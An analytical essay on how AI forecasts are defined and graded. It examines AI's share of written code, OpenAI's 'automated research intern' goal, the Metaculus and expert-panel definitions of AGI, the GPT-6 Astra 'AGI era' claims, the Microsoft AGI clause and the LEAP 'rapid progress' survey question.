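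If every line were worth the same, those programmers would be producing eleven times as much. Greenblatt guesses that an AI share of 90 percent would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value. One reader of his article objected that engineers review code before merging it, so a 90 percent share of merged code should mean output had risen at least fourfold. Neither had measured the productivity gain. Their disagreement shows that even people who accept the same share of code can tell little from it about how much work AI is doing.

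A company can also push up AI's share of the code. Greenblatt mentions that AI companies encourage staff to use the company's own AI tools as much as possible, partly to learn how the tools work. Telling staff to let Claude type every small edit would raise that share without making anybody faster.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI (2025) announced its goal in a livestream on October 28. Pachocki said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, with the help of a large amount of computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by then. Both warned that the dates could be badly wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reports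 that Altman, in a summary he posted online, spoke of running the systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

A reporter for The Information called this a "very specific prediction". It was specific about the month, but OpenAI hadn't said what an automated intern would have to do. Some interns spend the summer fixing scripts, while a good one may contribute to a published paper.

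OpenAI filled in the description over the next eleven months.

| Date | Source | What the intern would do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pachocki | "Meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers, using a lot of computing power |
| October 2025 | Altman | Work as an "intern-level" research assistant |
| March 2026 | Pachocki | Take on delegated tasks that would take a person a few days |
| April 2026 | Pachocki | Carry out specific technical ideas, with more limited autonomy than a full automated researcher |
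| September 2026 | OpenAI | Carry out well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

The March description comes from an MIT Technology Review interview summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. In April, the host of the podcast Unsupervised Learning asked Pachocki how OpenAI would know it had reached this goal. According to a transcript of the episode, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he said an intern differs from a full researcher in how long the system can work "mostly autonomously" and how specific its instructions have to be. His example of a suitable instruction was a particular idea for running an evaluation differently, but he didn't give a length of time or a success rate.

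On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Pachocki had been talking for six months about tasks that take a few days, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI made up the definition afterwards. But the wording had become easier to satisfy. "Under human direction" allows more help than "mostly autonomously", and "including" means that only some of the tasks need to be long. The definition no longer mentioned speeding up researchers or using huge numbers of chips, though the company did say its staff had the impression of a meaningful acceleration.

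### What OpenAI measured

Much of OpenAI's published evidence is about how heavily its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the second figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure would also rise if agents ran all night and produced nothing useful.

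Each researcher was also running more experiments, but OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power than in 2025. Staff were asking fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, apparently because agents could answer them. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the agents' output.

The success rate on tasks is closer to what the definition requires. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The text gives no such figure for longer tasks, and "a few days" of a researcher's time would be several times longer. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex,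 so the share is probably higher for tasks of a few days.

The success rates exclude every task whose outcome was uncertain. This could make the agents look more capable than they are if those tasks tended to be difficult, but the published text doesn't include enough information to tell how large the effect is.

Suppose researchers gave an agent 100 tasks and it completed 60, but someone had to intervene in 35 of those. The agent would pass if an intern had to succeed at least half the time under human direction, but fail if it had to do so without help, because it completed only 25 tasks that way. OpenAI's definition sets neither a success rate nor a limit on interventions, so a grader can't determine from it which rule to use.

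### Other people's grades

The claim has had little outside assessment. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, gave a 43 percent chance that the announcement satisfied a milestone requiring an "autonomous" system. Its forecasters had access to the announcement, and their low confidence came largely from "deep ambiguity" over whether the system met the milestone's strict requirements, which means the milestone's wording fails the clairvoyance test.

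Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it, measured it and announced the result, and that nobody outside could check the work. The article says the metrics are probably accurate, and that the need for supervision fits the label because human interns need managing too. It suggests checking whether OpenAI starts to release better models faster than before. Outsiders could see this more easily, but more chips or more staff could also speed up releases.

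Other people interpreted the goal as a comparison with human interns. In July 2026, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. By that test, OpenAI may have met its goal two months early. But Brown works for the company, and preferring the model for most tasks doesn't mean it can do the rest of an intern's job. The reporter then suggested that human internships at OpenAI would be scarce, so here too a claim about capability became a claim about jobs.

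Pachocki and Altman had both described an internal research goal, but some readers expected a product. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* took Altman to be promising the intern to "the wider population" and described it as ChatGPT with extra functions. The Decoder wrote that it would "ship" in September. When OpenAI said it had met the goal, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* called the system a tool for "menial tasks", a poor description of work that would take a skilled researcher several days.

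| What "research intern" means | Position in September 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Does well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them days long | OpenAI says its measurements show this | Right, on the company's word |
| Does such tasks mostly without help | People intervened in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks | Doubtful |
| Is more useful than a human intern for most tasks | One senior OpenAI researcher says so | Possibly right |
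| Speeds up OpenAI's research meaningfully | Staff have that impression, but the figures are hard to interpret | Unproven |
| Is a new product for the public | OpenAI had set an internal goal | Not part of the forecast |

### What the companies could have published in advance

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, so graders could choose a population that made him right or wrong, and he could do the same in reply. OpenAI's forecast, by contrast, was always about its own research staff, but the company controlled the definition, the measurements and the verdict, so outsiders have to trust its calculations. Companies naturally want to announce that they have hit a target, although self-congratulation was not OpenAI's only message. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki published a warning at the same time about the dangers of faster AI progress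 and called for companies to slow down.

Amodei could have settled most of the argument about his forecast by adding one sentence that said what would be counted and when. Greenblatt's article suggests counting code that people at Anthropic write, or might otherwise have written, as part of their normal work, measured mainly by what they merge. It would exclude code that models generate during their own training. Amodei could have said that there was a 65 percent chance of AI writing at least 90 percent of those lines in the second week of September 2025, and that Anthropic would publish the count. Greenblatt estimated that AI's share was about 50 percent, in which case the forecast would have failed. He wanted the company to report the share in a formal document such as a system card, the safety and testing report that accompanies a new model, because he trusts those more than remarks in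 interviews.

This would have worked only for Anthropic's code. Nobody counts all the code in the world, so a forecast about everyone's code would need a substitute, such as a named survey or a sample from GitHub. The answer would depend on which one Amodei picked.

OpenAI could have published a pass mark in October 2025, specifying how long the tasks would be, what share the system had to complete, and how many times a person could step in. An earlier question on the prediction market site Manifold, *AI for AI 1* (2024), asked when AI would be able to do "intern-level" machine learning engineering and listed what that involved. The system had to avoid trivial mistakes, such as testing a model on the data used to train it, but didn't have to invent new algorithms or do difficult work with many computers at once. The author allowed one month for changes to the rules. The list is about engineering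 more than research, and someone would still have to judge each item, but forecasters could see what "intern" was supposed to mean before betting.

Announcing a pass mark wouldn't let outsiders verify the result. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep its research tasks secret, but it could show a sample to an independent judge and publish only the rule and the score.

OpenAI's next target, due in March 2028, has the same problem. Pachocki described it in 2025 as "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher", and Altman said that OpenAI would rather "define what that means" than look for a definition of artificial general intelligence that satisfied everyone. In another statement, OpenAI wrote that by that month it "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working alongside its staff. If agents were doing a third of the company's research under close supervision in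 March 2028, that would fit the second description but not the first. OpenAI has about 17 months left to say which description it will use.

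## Forecasts of "AGI" and what each one requires

Altman had good reason to avoid defining artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term loosely means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Well-known forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to 2050, but the forecasters were answering different questions. Two of the most quoted questions are on the forecasting site Metaculus. A third comes from an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions.

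### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is the early text of a question now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). It requires a single system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy. A harder question, about the "first general AI system", opened in August 2020, and at least some people can pass each of its tests. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has part of that question's text as of March 2026, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another prediction site, has an older version in full.

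| Area tested | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Average at least 90 percent on a set of questions from many fields, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
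| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of a 2015–2020 SAT, reading images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data | Solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one answer per problem |
| Games or robotics | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions |

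In a Turing test, judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, they ask questions designed to expose the machine. The Winograd challenge tests whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to in sentences where only common sense gives the answer.

Both questions also require the system to be "unified". For instance, it should be able to explain its reasoning on a test question, or report on its progress while playing the game or building the car. This rules out a bundle of separate programs that each do one task.

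Either question would resolve with a demonstration that an existing system meets the criteria or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that it can. If people dispute whether a system qualifies as weakly general, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. A similar committee can also resolve the harder question. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which may be well before the ruling.

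### The expert panel's definition

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. For this survey, AGI was a commercially available system that met two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
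- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Participants gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. This is a panel-vote question, so forecasters have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the technology.

The Metaculus questions are about capability, so a laboratory could satisfy either without selling anything. The panel's definition is closer to deployment, because the system must be for sale within a price limit. None of the three requires adoption, so all three could resolve "yes" while most offices still employed as many people as before.

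Even the institute's article describes the definition in two ways. A footnote summarises AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, and the footnote leaves out the cost limit and the vote.

### Why the dates are two decades apart

By late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected both of their milestones much sooner than the panel had expected AGI in the spring.

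| Event | Forecasters | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About 1,800 Metaculus users | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First general AI system | About 1,900 Metaculus users | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | AI experts | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 |
| Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | Superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | – |

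The condition "if before 2100" makes the panel's dates look earlier. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the vote would go that way before 2100. Multiplying the panel's conditional probabilities by 80 percent gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance does not reach 50 percent until the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. The same adjustment would barely affect the Metaculus dates, because forecasters in February 2025 gave only a 1.7 percent chance that the first general AI system would arrive after 2199, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

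The Metaculus medians from June 20, 2026 are a better comparison for the experts' date of 2050 because the forecasts were made at about the same time. The medians were June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for the first general system. The experts' date was about 22 years later than the median for weakly general AI.

Just over four and a half of those years separate the two Metaculus questions. The two groups of forecasters are similar in size and probably overlap heavily, so most of that gap should come from the definitions. Another three years separate the superforecasters from the experts. Both groups answered the same question, so that gap comes from the difference in forecasters. The remaining 14 years, from early 2033 to 2047, could come from the definitions, the forecasters or both. If both differences widen the gap, the definitions, including the use of a vote, account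 for about 20 to 85 percent of the total.

The true figure is probably in the upper part of that range. A machine could pass all four tests for the first general system and still be worse than a good accountant at much of an accountant's job. One person could therefore expect a machine to pass the tests in 2033 and the panel's AGI to arrive in 2047 without contradiction. But the choice of forecasters can also matter a great deal. The institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success, and superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Asking the same people all three AGI questions would show how much of the difference between forecasts comes from the definitions.

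### Tests that go out of date

The Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, last took place in 2019, before the weakly general question opened. The criterion can still be applied because it refers to a test "of the type" that would win the prize, but someone has to decide which newer tests are similar enough.

The limit on SAT papers is more outdated. In 2020, it was a sensible way to stop a system from memorising the exam. Companies now train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, which probably includes more than ten SAT papers, though outsiders usually can't check. A model trained on that many papers would fail the criterion as written, even with a perfect score.

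Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises a February 2026 post in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that AI had met three of the four criteria. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The website reported in its headline that GPT-4.5 was nearing the milestone, but the question requires one system to meet all four criteria, and the three passes belonged to three different models. A newer model might well pass all three, but someone still has to run the tests, and an AI company has little commercial reason to spend time on a 1980s video game under rules written for a forecasting site.

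The harder question used to require an average of 90 percent on Hendrycks's question set and at least 75 percent on every subject in it. By March 2026, only the average requirement remained, so a system that averaged 92 percent but scored 70 percent in one subject would now pass. Manifold's copy is meant to resolve by the same criteria as the original, but its text still includes the 75 percent minimum, so someone betting there could be relying on a rule that no longer applies.

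Neither question had resolved by late October 2026. Forecasters on the weakly general AI question still put a quarter of their probability on dates before September 23, which had passed more than a month earlier. This can make sense, because an existing system could later be ruled to have already qualified. Some of the probability may also come from people who haven't updated old forecasts.

### Do forecasters answer the criteria or the label?

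Forecasters disagree about how to interpret these medians. Some trust regular users to read the rules and predict exactly the event the rules define. Others suspect that many people see "general AI" in the title and answer according to how close AGI feels.

At least some people read the rules. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one user bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. The final decision depended on agreement among "industry experts", and one commenter objected that such experts are biased.

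The way the Metaculus medians have moved gives a weak test of the two explanations.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI got ten months later, while the forecast date for the first general system got eight months earlier. If all the forecasters had been answering how near AGI felt, both dates should have moved in the same direction. The later date for weakly general AI makes more sense if forecasters had noticed that nobody was finishing the list of tests.

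Both dates then moved sharply earlier between July and October, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Astra did very well at working out the rules of unfamiliar games, which is relevant to *Montezuma's Revenge*. It is less clear why its release would move the date for a robot that assembles model cars two years earlier. Forecasters may expect better models to speed up robotics, or they may have reacted to talk of AGI. The medians aren't enough to tell which, but the October shift is better evidence that forecasters were responding to the label "AGI" than anything in the previous nine months.

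A forecaster who follows the criteria closely may still not be predicting what readers care about. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether its author will feel comfortable using the name AGI for whatever system resolves the harder Metaculus question. Traders in this small market gave a 76 percent chance that the Metaculus question would prove too weak.

Readers of a headline usually see only the label. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reposted an article about the weakly general question, whose median forecast was then January 2026. The article's text included the word "weak", but the headline didn't. The forecasters had given only a 50 percent chance that the criteria would be met by that date. A reader who took the headline as a firm prediction would still mark it wrong, unless someone later rules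 that a system announced before then met the criteria.

### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he also said that when people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model."

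Taken literally, this is a forecast about what people will say later. It resembles a question settled by panel vote, except that Brockman didn't specify who would be looking back or how many of them would have to agree. "Might" also leaves the probability open. He was more definite about his own opinion. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that he personally thought "we're there". But he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, notes that OpenAI's launch page didn't declare Astra to be AGI.

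OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares Astra with that definition and finds it more autonomous than any earlier OpenAI model. Astra scored 59.3 percent on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on one that involves automating whole workflows. Those scores don't show that it outperforms people at most work, and OpenAI hasn't said how to measure "most". Unlike the panel's definition, the Charter's makes no exception for physical work.

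Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Brockman and called Astra's launch a sign that the AGI era had arrived, according to ynet's *מנכ"ל אנבידיה ומדעני OpenAI קובעים פה אחד*. The article notes that Nvidia has a strong interest in its position in the AI chip market.

Much of the case for calling Astra AGI rested on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 99.9 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7 percent with the standard version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, told people not to conclude that Astra is AGI. It called Astra meaningful progress but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Information Age (2026) also quotes Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, who said that the test measures one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

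Goldstuck suggested a different test, writing that if OpenAI really believed Astra was AGI, the company could have let it give the briefing and answer the reporters' questions. He thought ordinary users might well experience Astra as AGI, but that this would not make it AGI.

Suppose a forecaster had given a 20 percent chance that AGI would exist by the end of September 2026. The forecast's Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.64 if AGI existed by then and 0.04 if it didn't, so the score depends on whose definition of AGI is used.

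| Definition | Did AGI exist by the end of September 2026? |
|---|---|
| Brockman's personal view | Yes |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not shown, and not formally claimed |
| Weakly general AI on Metaculus | Unresolved, but a later ruling could say yes |
| First general AI system on Metaculus | Probably not, since OpenAI's demonstrations were of computer work and not robotics |
| The expert panel's definition | Almost certainly not |

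Brockman's remark doesn't resolve either Metaculus question. Both can be resolved by a statement from the developers, but the developers have to state that the system meets the listed criteria, and "we're there" doesn't mention any of them, such as those involving Atari games and model cars.

Questions about what OpenAI claims, rather than what its model can do, can also be hard to grade. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI, and the question resolved "no". If the same question had been asked about Astra, a grader would have had to decide whether a personal opinion that OpenAI's president gave at a company briefing counted as a claim by the company.

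Hendrycks and colleagues propose a more precise definition of AGI, which compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas of cognition. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* reports scores of 27 percent for GPT-4 and 58 percent for GPT-5, and treats anything above 95 percent as AGI. A system that scored 50 percent or less in any one area could not pass, even with full marks in the other nine. A forecast based on this score would be much easier to grade than one about AGI in general, though people could still argue about how to test each area.

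### When a contract depended on AGI

For several years, the meaning of AGI also affected a business agreement. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, had commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the companies tried to make that condition usable.

In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The Charter's definition was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars. The Information later reported that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

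Despite its dollar figure, the test was imprecise because "the ability to generate" is a claim about feasibility. OpenAI could have argued that its systems were able to make $100 billion long before anyone had earned it. The test also had little to do with the Charter. A popular chatbot full of advertisements might make that much money without outperforming people at most work, and a system that did outperform them might make very little if competitors offered the same thing cheaply.

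In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. An outside panel made sense because a declaration would benefit OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the procedure for verifying it had not changed.

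Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the condition with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft therefore no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out what each side owes.

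The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the expert panel, but Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder also reports that it has gone. Under the published terms, the payments and the licence run to fixed dates, so nobody needs to declare or verify AGI any more. If Brockman had spoken under the 2025 terms, the companies might have had to decide whether his personal view was a formal declaration that the panel should examine. By September 2026, his remark had had no apparent effect on the published terms.

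The change also made a forecast harder to grade. Manifold's market on the Hendrycks definition lists several events, one of which is OpenAI announcing that it has achieved AGI "in the manner legally relevant for its agreement with Microsoft". If the clause has been removed, no announcement can meet that condition, and whoever resolves the entry will have to choose between marking it "no" and annulling it.

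## An expert panel asked about "rapid progress"

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median date for AGI is 2050, has also answered a question that doesn't use the term. The question described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute asked the experts how the panel would vote, rather than how likely each level was, but reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

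The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025 and surveys its members monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the first three surveys of 339 experts in computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Superforecasters and members of the public also took part.

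Respondents predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of AI progress. In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" and compare the forecasts with the votes. Because the outcome is a panel vote, the institute can score the forecasts without an objective measure of AI progress.

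On average, the experts expected 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid", 28 percent to choose "slow", and about half to choose "moderate". In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented these shares as probabilities, such as "a 23% chance". Just before that, they said the question was about what the "average LEAP panelist" would say, which differs from both a share of the panel and a probability. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also treated the 23 percent as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress.

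### Three scenarios over three and a half pages

Each scenario was several paragraphs long. These are some of the abilities they described.

| Area | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
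| Customer service | AI resolves most complaints, alongside a human team | AI could replace nearly the whole team | No human can outperform AI |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by people | Good enough for a mainstream publisher, after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do this in any US home, as fast as most people and without help | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
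| Driverless cars | Still can't go everywhere a human driver can | Can go anywhere a human driver can | Are 99.9 percent safer than human drivers, and can go off-road |

Under the instructions, the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption. A capability counted if an AI system existed that could do the task about as reliably as a professional, at a computing cost no higher than the professional's salary. This is stricter than the AI Impacts definition, under which a task is feasible if a laboratory could build the system within a year.

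With its scenarios and rules, the question ran to about three and a half pages. It first asked how the panel would vote, then told respondents to select the scenario "you feel best represents your views", which is a different question. It didn't mention the future vote again until the resolution criteria at the end. Someone who had just read about prize-winning novels and robot plumbers could easily have forgotten that the number they had to give was a share of votes.

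### One number and three possible questions

Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed the problem in November 2025, and a critic who writes online as titotal analyzed its consequences. Bouchard compared it to an election. A pollster who is sure a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote would put the candidate's chance of winning close to 100 percent, not 55 percent.

Readers could take "23 percent" to mean the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will get the most votes, or the share of the panel that will vote for it. Suppose the panel votes in December 2030, and 45 percent choose "rapid", 35 percent "moderate" and 20 percent "slow". An expert who had answered 23 percent would get these scores, where lower is better.

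| What the reader takes "23 percent" to mean | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that progress is rapid | People can still disagree | No score |
| The chance that "rapid" gets the most votes | It did | (0.23 − 1)² = 0.59 |
| The share of the panel that chooses "rapid" | 45 percent | (0.23 − 0.45)² = 0.05 |

The best answer to give also depends on the question. In titotal's example, a forecaster believes there is a 23 percent chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, the forecaster thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the panel will say so. If it isn't, there is still a 20 percent chance that the panel will say "rapid" by mistake. The chance that "rapid" wins the vote is therefore

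0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

or about 36 percent. The answer is higher than the forecaster's belief because progress probably won't be rapid, which gives the panel more opportunities to say "rapid" wrongly than to miss it. If the panel had only a 10 percent chance of being wrong in either case, the answer would still be 28 percent.

### Why the scoring rule changes the best answer

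The share of votes is harder to forecast with a single number. titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 would choose it if it isn't. The forecaster still gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. The best number of votes to predict depends on how the institute penalises errors.

If the penalty is the absolute error (the number of votes by which the forecast misses), the best answer is 13. An answer of 14 would be one vote closer to the result if progress is rapid but one vote further away if it isn't, and the second case is more than three times as likely.

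Squared error punishes large misses much more. If the forecaster says 13 and the panel gives "rapid" 49 votes, the penalty is 36², or 1,296. Saying 14 would reduce that to 1,225 and add a penalty of only 1 if progress isn't rapid. A 23 percent chance of saving 71 is worth far more than a 77 percent chance of losing 1, so the forecaster should keep raising the answer until it reaches the average of the two results, weighted by their chances:

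0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 votes

| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 votes (23 percent of the panel) | 8.3 | 298 |
| 21 votes (37 percent of the panel) | 12.6 | 230 |

The answers titotal gives, 11 and 20 votes, are slightly too low, but the argument holds. Squared error rewards forecasting the mean, and absolute error rewards forecasting the median. The forecaster who says 21 votes doesn't expect the panel to cast 21 votes for "rapid" in either case. Thirteen votes is 23 percent of the panel, which matches the forecaster's belief only by coincidence.

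According to titotal, the institute uses squared error. Respondents read in the question only that the institute would use an "intersubjective metric", a way of scoring people against one another's answers, and that details were in a separate tab.

We can run the same arithmetic backwards to see what a respondent who answered 23 percent might have believed. If they expected the panel to vote as in titotal's example and wanted the best score under squared error, they thought rapid progress had less than a 1 percent chance. If they expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, they thought it had a 23 percent chance. If they expected 70 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" when it was true and 5 percent when it wasn't, they thought it had about a 28 percent chance. Readers can't tell from the published average which of these beliefs respondents held.

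### What the institute corrected

The institute accepted the criticism. By early December 2025, it had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panel members will choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, a co-author, argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main findings. titotal agreed that the mistake didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

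The new wording describes the question correctly, but we can't tell from it what respondents thought they were answering. One superforecaster said he had misread the question. If people who forecast for a hobby or a living could make that mistake, members of the public probably did too. The institute had already excluded a question about students' use of AI from its analysis because so many people had misinterpreted it. Nobody knows how many misread the scenario question, so even the corrected 23 percent may mix beliefs with expected votes.

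### The case for asking about a vote

The report had good reason not to simply ask how likely rapid progress was. The forecasts were meant to show later which experts had forecast well, and people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Even a clairvoyant would need to be told how to weigh superb software against clumsy robots, but could say at once how many panel members will choose "rapid" in December 2030.

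In the next question of the same survey, Murphy and colleagues asked for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 would match each level of a scale that runs from a "technology of the month" to an event that alters the fate of the planet. They told respondents that the question would never resolve, because it was "inherently subjective", and asked for their true beliefs. They offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations instead of scoring the answers.

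A question without a score can still show how experts' expectations change, though not who will be right. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's impact again in April and May 2026. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on the scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity.

Karger also defended panel votes as a way to separate a forecaster's own bias from the forecast. He imagined a stubborn man called Bob, who will say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario whatever happens. Researchers can ask Bob to predict what his peers will say and reward him for accuracy, which gives him a reason to set his bias aside.

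But Bob's forecast of the vote still depends on what he expects AI to do, so one answer isn't enough to separate his views about AI from his views about his peers. titotal describes two people who both say that "rapid" has a 50 percent chance of winning. One thinks there is an even chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel to recognise it. The other has a quite different view of AI but thinks the panel will vote at random. A good score would show only that they had predicted the vote well, which they could do without understanding AI.

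Few people are likely to do the necessary calculations in the middle of a long survey, and most readers of the results want to know what experts believe about AI. A panel vote makes it possible to score forecasts about something as broad as AI progress, but forecasters then have to predict what the panel will say about progress instead of progress itself, which is what readers care about. This is the trade-off between rigour and relevance that Tetlock describes.

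The makeup of the panel can also affect the result. In the question, the panel was 40 percent computer scientists and 10 percent economists. In the group of 339 that the institute reported on in November, those shares were about 22 and 20 percent. Under the rules, the institute will recruit a panel with the original mix if the mix changes "significantly", but the rules don't define that word. The difference in mix may matter little, since the institute found that experts from different fields gave similar forecasts.

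### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario, the lowest option respondents had, involved a great deal of progress. Bouchard thought AI with those abilities would be close to AGI and gave it less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing by the end of 2030. Calling the scenario "slow" could make it look like the least progress to expect. At the time, Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, although the details of that question were different.

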